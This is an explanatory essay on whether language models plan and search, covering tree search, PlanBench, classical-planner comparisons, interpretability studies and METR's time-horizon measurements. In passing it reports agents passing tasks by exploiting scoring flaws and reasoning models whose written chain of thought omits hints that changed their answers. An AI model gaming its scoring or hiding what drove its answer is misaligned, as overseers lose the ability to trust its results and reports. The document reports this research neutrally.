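Tree of Thoughts, which Yao and colleagues introduced in May 2023, was the best-known early attempt to add search to a language model. The model proposes several next steps, rates how promising each looks, and continues from the best. In the most famous test, it had to combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 2, 5, 8 and 11, for example, a solver can subtract 5 from 11 to get 6, divide 8 by 2 to get 4, and multiply 6 by 4. But if it starts by adding 8 and 11, it can no longer reach 24. GPT-4 solved 4% of these puzzles when it wrote out its steps in a single line of reasoning, and 74% with Tree of Thoughts.

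This result encouraged the idea that GPT-4 already had the knowledge to plan and only needed a search procedure around it. But the puzzle is very similar to a board game. Each arithmetic step has a known result, there are only a few dozen possible first steps, and the model can easily rule out many hopeless positions. On a creative writing task in the same research, the average coherence score rose only from 6.9 to 7.6 out of 10.

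Other researchers adapted MCTS itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the usual method, which keeps AlphaZero's formula but sets P to the language model's probability of writing a particular step. To evaluate a step, the program lets the model continue its reasoning to an answer and scores the result. Each round therefore takes much more computation than in chess, where the network evaluates a position in a single pass.

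In 2024 Koh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried tree search with agents that use websites. Their program explored several actions from a page, and GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, rated how close each resulting screen was to the goal. To return to an earlier page, the program reset the website and repeated the actions that had led there. Search raised the success rate from about 19% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a benchmark of tasks on imitation shopping, classified-advertisement and forum sites, and from 15% to 19.2% on WebArena, a related benchmark.

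These were useful gains, but they depended on private copies of websites that the researchers could reset. On a real shopping site, an agent that clicked "Buy" to see what happened would have placed an actual order.

WebDreamer, published later that year, tried to avoid this problem by having the language model predict in words what each candidate action would do before the agent clicked anything. The model then scored the predicted outcomes, and the agent carried out only the best action. On VisualWebArena, this raised the success rate from about 18% to 24%, nearly as much as real tree search did, and required far fewer actions on the site.

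WebDreamer therefore avoided having to undo actions, but it had to rely more on predicting their consequences. A model can probably guess that "Add to basket" puts an item in the basket, because most shops work that way. It is less likely to know that a particular insurer's software automatically sends a letter when someone changes a claim's status. The method is weakest with unfamiliar software, where an agent most needs to plan ahead.

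### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

The most informative evidence against tree search in language models comes from DeepSeek's January 2025 preprint on its reasoning model R1. The company had tried to repeat AlphaZero's success. It had a model divide its answers into steps, used a value network to guide MCTS towards correct answers, and then trained both the model and the value network on what the search found, which in principle would improve the next round of search.

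DeepSeek's search did not work well enough to keep. DeepSeek blamed the number of possible continuations, which is vastly greater than in chess. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, and an answer can contain thousands of tokens. DeepSeek limited how far each branch could grow, but then the search could get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. It also found it hard to train a network to evaluate unfinished answers, and poor evaluations misdirect every step of the search. RL that rewarded only the final outcome avoided both difficulties.

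DeepSeek also abandoned process reward models, which score each step, so it gave up both ingredients in Lambert's guess about Q\*. But it said that its failure did not prove others would fail, and that tree search could still improve a finished model's answers if a good value network guided it.

Plain RL contains a little search. GRPO, DeepSeek's training algorithm, also compares several attempts and favours the best, but only during training and only one level deep. The result is less surprising given Hamrick and colleagues' experiments with MuZero, where search too helped mainly during training and shallow search was often enough.

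But GRPO's search is much cruder than AlphaZero's, because it doesn't identify which step determined the outcome. Tree search could still do better, and researchers have kept trying to get that improvement from it.

*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026), published in November, says that training with tree search can still bring only modest gains over methods like GRPO. It attributes this to the visit counts. In chess, each move is a different choice, so a low count means the program has neglected that move. In language, "let the width be *x*" and "call the width *x*" are different branches but the same decision, so a program that counts them separately keeps exploring new wordings of ideas it has already tried.

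The paper's method, LPC-MCTS, replaces the count for each branch with a learned estimate of how often the search has made a similar decision. Results from one branch can then affect other branches that follow similar reasoning. LPC-MCTS did better than strong MCTS baselines on search tasks and on mathematics problems where the model could use tools. This makes it a better kind of tree search, but doesn't show that tree search should replace plain RL.

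Commercial developers have adopted the simpler method of exploring several lines of reasoning in parallel. In 2025 Google released Gemini Deep Think, which combines these lines before it answers, and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy had several agents work on a problem at once. These systems search widely but not deeply, and they need no visit counts. A leading developer may be using tree search in secret, but nobody has publicly shown that it is behind the recent improvement in agents.

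### Search with an exact checker

Search has done much better where a computer can check the result exactly. AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, writes mathematical proofs in the programming language Lean. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow and shows what remains to be proved after each valid one, and AlphaProof can always return to an earlier step. The possible steps are endless, but a trained language model suggests promising ones. AlphaProof used an AlphaZero-style search to solve three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepMind's geometry program solved a fourth, bringing the combined score to silver-medal level.

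A year later, a version of Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six new problems, a gold-medal score. It worked in ordinary language and within the contest's four-and-a-half-hour limit, whereas AlphaProof had needed up to three days and had relied on people to translate the problems into Lean. So tree search over formal proofs was not necessary at this level, even in mathematics, where an exact checker is available. A checker is still valuable for research, where there is no answer sheet and a mistake in a long proof can go unnoticed.

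DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, searches for better computer programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the system uses the best ones as starting points for more changes. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the standard method, based on work from 1969, needed 49. It also improved how Google schedules work across its data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

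Hassabis told Kantrowitz that DeepMind combines language models with evolutionary methods in this way to "discover new knowledge", because existing methods may not be enough. AlphaEvolve is a partial answer to Byrnes, who doubts that systems trained on human text can keep adding to what people know. The evaluator can give a better program a higher score even if nobody has written one like it. But people have to supply the evaluator. A company could use AlphaEvolve to shorten a delivery route, but it would struggle to write a program that scores a marketing strategy or an apology.

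### Whether a long chain of thought is a search

Reasoning models often try an approach, find a problem, go back and try another before they answer. If this counts as search, the people who predicted in 2023 that search was the missing piece were closer to the truth than the failure of tree search suggests.

The case for calling it search starts with reinforcement learning, which should favour backing out of mistakes because models that do so get the reward more often than those that press on. DeepSeek's R1-Zero developed this habit without being explicitly rewarded for it. Language models can also learn to write out a search as text. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), researchers trained a model to track a board, write a tree of possible moves in its output, and then choose one. The model played better with this search than without it.

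Searching in text has an advantage over MCTS because the model can write down in its chain of thought why an approach failed and use that explanation in its next attempt, whereas a failed branch in a tree passes back only a number. This largely answers Understanding AI's 2023 whiteboard objection within a single problem, but the model loses what it learned when the conversation ends.

The counterargument is that nothing in a chain of thought makes the search thorough. AlphaZero's formula eventually forces it to return to moves it has neglected, while a reasoning model may repeat the same mistake in new words. In 2025 Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models often abandoned promising approaches before developing them, and that discouraging them from switching raised their accuracy. A model usually checks its own work, so a misunderstanding that causes a mistake can also cause the model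 to approve the result.

The text may not even show accurately how the model reached its answer. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and R1 in 39%. The text might therefore appear to compare three options when the model had already selected one.

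It seems fair to call it "search" when a model tries several approaches and the failed ones affect its final answer. Researchers can test for this by removing or altering an abandoned attempt and checking whether the answer changes. Some long chains of thought would probably pass, and others would turn out to be padding. Trying approaches this way is closer to how a person works through a problem than to how AlphaZero searches, and it isn't guaranteed to find the best option.

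### The prediction that search was the one missing piece

The most specific form of the prediction was that developers would put something like AlphaGo's tree search around a language model or use it in training. So far this looks mostly wrong. DeepSeek tried tree search and got better results without it. Tree search did help early web agents, but the gains were modest and came on sites the researchers could reset.

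Shane Legg's version, that models would have to search to solve problems creatively, has held up better. The large improvement in mathematics and programming since 2024 came from models that spend much longer on a problem and can go back and change course, which GPT-4 could not do. But they gained this ability through reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, which most of the speculation about Q\* did not anticipate.

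Even on this generous reading, search was not the only thing agents lacked. Researchers found something close to the predicted breakthrough, but other limits then held agents back.

Games also made search look more capable by itself than it is. Search raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by more than 2,000 points because Go already met all four conditions. For office work, somebody has to create those conditions. An insurer could use ordinary engineering to give its agent a test copy of the claims system, where the agent could try an action, see the result and undo it. With similarly ordinary engineering, the insurer could hold outgoing letters for an hour so that a person or another model could stop a bad one.

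Reliable evaluation is harder to provide. An agent with a perfect copy of the claims system could try fifty ways of handling a complaint and still not know which was best. More computation might make its choice worse, because searching more options gives it more chances to find one that the evaluator scores too highly. A general way to judge unfinished work of this kind might well count as a breakthrough, and it would make search useful in many more jobs.

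## Whether current models plan

A language model could plan without a search program around it by predicting the results of its possible actions and choosing one, either in its chain of thought or inside the network. Researchers disagree about whether today's models do this, partly because they use the word "planning" for three different things.

### Three things called planning

A plausible plan is text that reads like a plan, and in 2023 GPT-4 could write one for almost anything. In a valid plan, every step is possible when it is taken, and the last step reaches the goal. A program can check whether a plan is valid if someone has written down the rules.

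When people say that an agent must be able to plan, they usually mean model-based planning, which is choosing actions by predicting and judging their results. The planner needs a description of the current situation, *s*, a way to predict the situation T(*s*, *a*) that would follow from an action *a*, and a way to judge how good any situation is, V. To look one step ahead, it picks the action with the highest V(T(*s*, *a*)). To look further, it applies T to its own prediction, so two actions lead to T(T(*s*, *a*₁), *a*₂). A system plans in this sense if something in it does each of these jobs and the results decide how it acts. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, recommended $70,000 for a public report by Jennifer Lin on whether language models have this ability.

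Describing the situation may be the bottleneck. A model can write each predicted situation into its chain of thought, which is practical if the situation fits in a few lines, as a chessboard does. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) found that models that write out predicted states cope better with long plans than models that name the next action directly. An insurance claim is harder to write down, since it includes what the customer believes and what a colleague promised her by phone. The model could keep some of this in its internal activations, but then it has only a fixed amount of computation per token.

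A valid plan doesn't prove that a model planned in this way, because the model might have remembered the answer or followed a recipe. Researchers therefore vary the problems to make memory and recipes less useful. A model can also predict well and still produce an invalid plan because it made a copying mistake.

### A Blocksworld problem

Most of the tests come from classical planning, an old branch of AI that describes the world as a list of facts and each action by its preconditions and effects. The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges lettered blocks. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes its four actions:

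| Action | What must be true first | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table with nothing on it, and the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table, and the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y with nothing on it, and the hand is empty | The hand holds X, and nothing is on Y |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X, and nothing is on Y | X is on Y, and the hand is empty |

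Suppose block C sits on block A, while A and block B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Putting A on B first fails, because B can't move onto C while A is on top of it. Putting B on C first also fails, because A is still underneath C. A valid plan has six actions: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B.

A planner that looked ahead would reject the two bad openings. But taking every tower apart and then building the new one from the bottom up produces the same six actions here. This method solves any Blocksworld problem without comparing alternatives, though often with more moves than necessary.

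Researchers write such planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) so that a program can check a proposed plan step by step and stop at the first impossible step. Classical planners such as LAMA solve them by search, guided by estimates of how far each situation is from the goal.

### Kambhampati's claim and the renaming test

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University has made the best-known case that language models can't plan. With Valmeekam, Guan and colleagues, he argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that they can neither plan nor check plans by themselves, and are better understood as approximate sources of knowledge. One of his reasons is that a model, unlike a search algorithm, uses the same computation on each token however hard the problem is. He proposes that the model suggest plans and a separate, reliable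 program check them.

The evidence came from PlanBench, a benchmark Kambhampati's group developed in 2022. Its best-known part has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 steps to solve. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested ten language models on these problems in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*. Without a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved about 35% of them, and the best model, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%.

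The group then made a "Mystery" version of Blocksworld by replacing its names with unhelpful ones. For example, "pick up" becomes "attack" (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2024, *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*). The rules and the shortest solutions stay the same. A classical planner does just as well, because it never uses the meanings of the words. A model that works from the rules in front of it should also cope, while one that relies on remembered text about stacking blocks should do much worse. GPT-4 solved one problem out of 600. Telling it what the new words stood for raised its score only to 10%.

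Renaming is an imperfect way to separate reasoning from recall, because people would also find "attack" harder to work with than "pick up". In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced words in 40 Blocksworld problems and tested an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B. It solved 67.5% with the normal words, 62.5% with a quarter of them replaced and 40% with all replaced. The familiar words helped, but this model did not depend on them as completely as GPT-4 had.

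OpenAI's o1-preview, the first release of its reasoning model, did better on these tests than earlier models when it came out in September 2024. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), it solved 97.8% of the ordinary PlanBench problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. When the researchers replaced the names with random strings, in case the Mystery words had leaked into its training data, it still solved 37.3%. On problems about moving packages by truck and aeroplane, it solved 94% in plain words and 52% after renaming.

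o1-preview was still an unreliable planner. It solved only 23.6% of Blocksworld problems that took 20 to 40 steps. When the goal was impossible to reach, it identified the problem as unsolvable in 27% of cases and wrote a full, useless plan in 54%. Fast Downward, a free classical planner, solved all 600 original problems in about a quarter of a second each.

Valmeekam and his co-authors called o1 a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model", instead of treating it as a counterexample to Kambhampati's claim about language models. This was fair to his argument, but the claim has little bearing on agents now, because the leading models are all reasoning models. The history somewhat supports the idea that planning once needed a breakthrough. Mystery scores hardly improved over years of larger models, then rose as soon as models were trained with RL on long chains of thought.

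### Frontier models against classical planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used a much harder test. The researchers wrote 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt at each problem, without tools, and a separate program checked every plan. Each classical planner had 30 minutes. The researchers later added newer Gemini models.

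| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a competition winner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

The best language models can now produce valid plans, even for large problems with meaningless names. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 within four months of each other in 2025, and Corrêa and colleagues attribute the large improvement between them to GPT-5's training for reasoning.

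Gemini 3.1 Pro could still have drawn on memory when it recognised a renamed domain, but recognition doesn't seem to have helped it much. Its chain of thought shows that it often recognised Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains from their structure, despite the random names. It never recognised the remaining four. After the renaming, it solved seven fewer problems in each group of four.

Following a recipe explains some of the scores better than planning does. In Blocksworld, Gemini often took everything apart and rebuilt it, which requires no comparison of alternatives. The frontier models also did best on tasks that repeat the same pattern of actions, such as making sandwiches for a roomful of children. In Sokoban, where pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 problems and the classical planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22. A lack of lookahead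 can't explain every weakness, though, because Gemini also trailed the classical planners at running a lift, which is simple but can take more than a thousand steps.

Even following a recipe requires a model to keep track of the situation for hundreds of steps. These results are therefore good evidence that the models can predict what actions do (T), but weaker evidence that they compare possible futures (V). The classical planners also still need far less computing power. They can solve some of the problems in seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory.

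### "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Apple researchers, made the most widely discussed argument that reasoning models don't really reason. It tested models on puzzles that could be made harder step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255. The models solved small towers, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles became too hard for them.

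One reply was that the models had run into limits on output length. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several models for a short program that would solve a tower of 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, and reported very high accuracy. It also noted that each move in this puzzle requires almost no decision, so a solution can be long without being hard to plan.

The Apple researchers had a good answer to the objection about output limits. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, long before the model could have run out of space. The program is also weak evidence of planning, because the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise whose solution appears many times in models' training data. The *Comment* called its testing preliminary.

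The other reply, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), weakened Apple's argument more. It noted that some of Apple's puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom, and six or more pairs can't do it in a boat that holds three. No model could have solved these puzzles, so Apple's results for six or more pairs show nothing about reasoning.

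The finding that still stands is that reasoning models of early 2025 lost track of a well-known procedure after a few dozen steps, but newer models seem to have largely overcome this. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026) tested seven current models on scrambled 4×4 sliding puzzles, asking for the shortest complete solution in one response, without tools. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on every attempt, both on 320 boards that needed between 10 and 40 moves and on 80 harder boards that needed 50 or 60.

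Astra's solutions to the harder boards averaged about 126 moves, and every move was legal. Tower of Hanoi is a different puzzle, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a model with a general inability to follow rules for more than a few dozen steps would be unlikely to achieve this. Cheaper current models still struggle. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 56% of the main boards and about 12% of the harder ones.

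The best models' solutions were inefficient, however. Astra found a shortest solution only 27% of the time on the main boards, and on the harder ones it typically took more than twice as many moves as necessary. The boards were also fairly easy. Cheng and Ling used only boards that could be solved in the fewest moves by bringing a tile closer to its place at every step, because they could then prove how long the shortest solution was. Many sliding puzzles require moving a tile away from its place first. They also scored only the finished list of moves, so a model may have tried alternatives in its reasoning that the scores didn't reflect. Still, a system that predicts the effects of its moves almost perfectly but compares few alternatives would produce results like these.

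### Acting one step at a time

An agent can also adjust its plan while carrying it out. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps, giving Claude Haiku 4.5 three minutes for each of 102 Blocksworld problems. In one version, the model wrote a complete plan and started again whenever a checker rejected it. In the other, the model took one action at a time in a simulator, saw the new arrangement of blocks after each action, and could reset the blocks.

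The model solved 65 problems by writing whole plans and 68 by acting step by step, which took nearly six times as many tokens per solution. Fast Downward solved 87. The researchers ran each problem only once, so the three extra solutions could be luck. The simulator also let the model give up. It did so on six problems that it judged impossible, but it had solved four of them by writing a whole plan.

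Göbel and colleagues think the feedback was too limited. The simulator showed that an action was allowed but not whether it had brought the goal closer, whereas a failing software test shows a coding agent what is wrong. The lack of a reliable way to judge unfinished work also limits search outside games. The comparison slightly favoured whole plans as well, because the model could discard plans the checker rejected and try again, typically about fifteen times on the problems it never solved.

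*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) found that models could do worse at solving planning problems when they acted through tools. An agent could check the situation repeatedly, within a budget of calls, but a single impossible action ended the attempt. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable problems by writing a complete plan in advance, while no agent that acted through tools solved more than 40%.

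An agent could always have read the task, written the same complete plan and carried it out, so the environment can't explain the difference. The agents changed the environment far more often than they checked its state. They also recognised fewer than 10% of the impossible tasks as impossible. The experiment used old models such as GPT-4o, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents, but it shows that an agent that can write valid plans may not do so.

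### What researchers have found inside networks

Tests of behaviour can't show how a model reached its answer, so some researchers have looked for plans in the network itself. In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The features that represent "rabbit" were active before the model wrote the first word of its line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they activated "green" instead, it wrote a line that led naturally to that word.

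The model had therefore chosen how the line would end and then written towards that ending, although it was trained to predict one word at a time. This is good evidence of aiming at a goal, but only slight evidence of model-based planning. The researchers didn't find the model working out several complete lines and comparing them, and the plan reached no further than the end of a line.

A much smaller network provides stronger evidence. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied one that had learned Sokoban by plain RL, with no search procedure or separate world model. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity whether it would later step onto each square or push a box there, and in which direction. The probes showed the network forming a route before its first move, and extending and revising it. When the researchers altered the internal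 record of the route, the network followed the altered version.

This comes close to the full definition, since the network predicts the results of possible moves and uses those predictions to choose one. It also shows that ordinary training can produce planning that nobody designed, which supports the view that nothing essential is missing. But the network plays one game with fixed rules, and it practised on an enormous number of levels. Nobody has found planning this complete inside a language model.

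Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested small open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 planning questions. They inferred two separate abilities from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The first is working out whether an action is possible and what it would change. The second is working out which situations can be reached and which ones any successful plan must pass through. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly affected the second. A harness that had the models keep files of visited situations and dead ends didn't help most of them either.

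Probes of these models' internal activity classified proposed answers as valid or invalid with 66% accuracy, while the models' own judgments were only 50% accurate. The models therefore contained useful information that their answers didn't reflect.

Huang and colleagues' result is consistent with the wasted moves in the sliding-puzzle solutions. In both cases, models are better at predicting the effect of a move than at identifying how the possible moves relate to the goal. If the largest models had the same weakness and scaling didn't fix it, that would give premise (a) some support from planning itself. So far, the evidence comes from models far smaller than those used in commercial agents.

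### When nobody supplies the rules

If a problem has exact rules, an agent may not need to do the planning itself, because it can write a program that does. In *LeanPlan* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote formulas that estimate how far a situation is from the goal, and proofs that the estimates are never too high. A planner using these formulas found provably shortest solutions to 281 of 900 competition problems, while Scorpion, the leading planner of this kind, solved 221. On 270 problems from three new domains, which the model can't have encountered on the public internet, the planner using the formulas solved 67 and Scorpion solved 51.

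Almost all the tests so far have given the model the rules, but office work rarely comes with them. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) is a little closer to office work because the agent must search a very large collection of software tools for the ones it needs. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 77% of the tasks, while most of the other models scored below 60%. ARC-AGI-3 tests more directly whether a model can discover rules, using interactive games that come without instructions.

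Suppose an insurer's agent has to settle a flood claim by the end of the month. It reads the manual, orders the steps correctly and allows two days for the surveyor's report, but everyone in the office knows that this surveyor takes three weeks unless someone phones him. More lookahead would not fix the plan, because each prediction would start from the same wrong assumption. A new employee would learn about the delay after making the mistake once.

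## How far current agents get

Planning puzzles leave out most of what makes a job difficult, so researchers also give agents whole tasks and count how many they finish. The results depend heavily on who chooses the tasks. On the best-known benchmark, the leading agents now complete tasks that take a skilled person about a week. At OpenAI and Google, where staff give agents tasks from their own research, agents probably reach an 80% success rate only on tasks shorter than twenty minutes.

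### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's benchmark expresses ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure because nobody can easily tell from an ordinary benchmark score what a system could do in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

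1. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task.
2. It puts the model in a harness and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

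The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of task length, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It amounts to this formula:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 4-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 64-hour one.

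The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and an agent is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. The long tasks METR has in mind are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

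METR rejects the reading of its chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people reposting it as one. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR measures the length of a task by timing skilled people, who have about five years' experience on average but are new to the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

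The measure has also been least certain for the best models. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks. Of the 31 that take eight hours or more, it had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest. With the new collection, GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and one version of GPT-4's fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although neither model had changed. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

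### The November 2026 update

METR published a harder set of tasks on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers models already on sale. Faisal (2026), citing a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

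The 2025 paper estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, so progress has clearly been faster lately. METR's January table gave 89 days, or just under three months, for models released since 2024. The new figure is a little longer, but the tasks have changed again, and an earlier change of tasks alone shortened the same estimate from 109 days to 89.

The update also included tasks that call for judgment. Models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR staff considered useful, and rated philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

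The same summary reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar. A proposal can be competent without being one a researcher would use, so the summary's two statements may both be true, but Faisal's is harder to reconcile with them. If the improvement is real, judgment is getting better under existing methods, though it started low and the measure depends on a few people's opinions. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to stay hard to establish.

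METR (2026) had used similar tasks in September to test whether Opus 5.5, then unreleased, would greatly speed up research at Anthropic. One was a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget, with results judged by speed. Another used arguments that people had rated, where quality is a matter of opinion. METR called the evaluation preliminary. METR had ten working days of access, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

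Current agents are weak at judgment, as critics of outcome-only RL predicted, but this doesn't show that improving it requires a breakthrough. Developers have had less time to work on rewards for judgment, and a model that designs a mediocre test may simply know less than METR's staff about which tests already exist.

### The arithmetic of reliability

Few employers would let an agent work unsupervised on tasks it gets right only half the time. A 99% horizon would be more useful to them, but METR doesn't publish one. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of broken tasks could distort the result.

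In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate it. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every hour of a task, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every hour. The 50% horizon is then a half-life:

chance of success = (1/2) raised to the power (t ÷ h)

With a half-life of 16 hours, the agent succeeds on half of 16-hour tasks and a quarter of 32-hour tasks. It succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks of about 5.2 hours or less, and at least 99% of the time on tasks of 14 minutes or less.

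METR's measured 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was 3 hours 6 minutes, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. (Ramez Naam, a technology writer, gives the 80% figure as about 4 hours.) Either value is well short of the 5.2 hours that Ord's model predicts. If METR's logistic curve passes through 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%, b is about 0.84, and the two models can be compared:

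| | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 50% success | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Longest task at 80% success | 5.2 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Longest task at 99% success | 14 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Success on a 64-hour task | 6% | 24% |

The 99% figures are extrapolations, and METR's data aren't enough to tell which is closer to the truth. But the agent does fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than it would with a constant failure rate.

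Ord's model is right that requiring agents to fail less often drastically shortens the tasks they can take on. The model also predicts that the length of task agents can complete should grow at the same pace at every success rate, and METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80%. Ord noticed that the success rate of METR's human testers fell more slowly with task length than his model predicts, and suggested that people are better at catching their earlier mistakes.

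The model wrongly treats tasks of the same length as equally hard for the agent. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon it then estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every run, six runs would all have succeeded on only about one task in 64.

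If an agent always gets burst-pipe claims right and subsidence claims wrong, an insurer can send it only the burst-pipe claims and have people handle the rest. The service would then be far more reliable than a 50% success rate suggests. But the insurer needs a record of past attempts to learn which claims the agent can handle, and nobody has such a record for the unfamiliar work that a capable general agent has to do. Running the agent again doesn't help much either if it fails the same tasks every time.

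### What happens on the companies' own work

OpenAI has published two accounts of how well agents do on its researchers' real tasks. The first, *Research acceleration*, appeared in September 2026. It used an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would have needed for each task in the researchers' coding-agent sessions and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. It excluded sessions with unclear outcomes. Over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

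In November came a sequel, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), with estimates of how often agents finished the work on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. People who have learned what an agent does well will give it more of that work.

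Agents' success varied a lot with the kind of work. They completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

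Agents did worst at writing code for running models, which is comparatively easy to test because it either produces the right output fast enough or doesn't. They did much better at communication, which has no answer key. These results don't fit neatly with the idea that agents are good wherever a program can check the answer. The tasks surely differ in difficulty, and people may accept a passable status report more readily than passable code. Still, the kind of checking that RL needs is only one factor in how useful an agent is.

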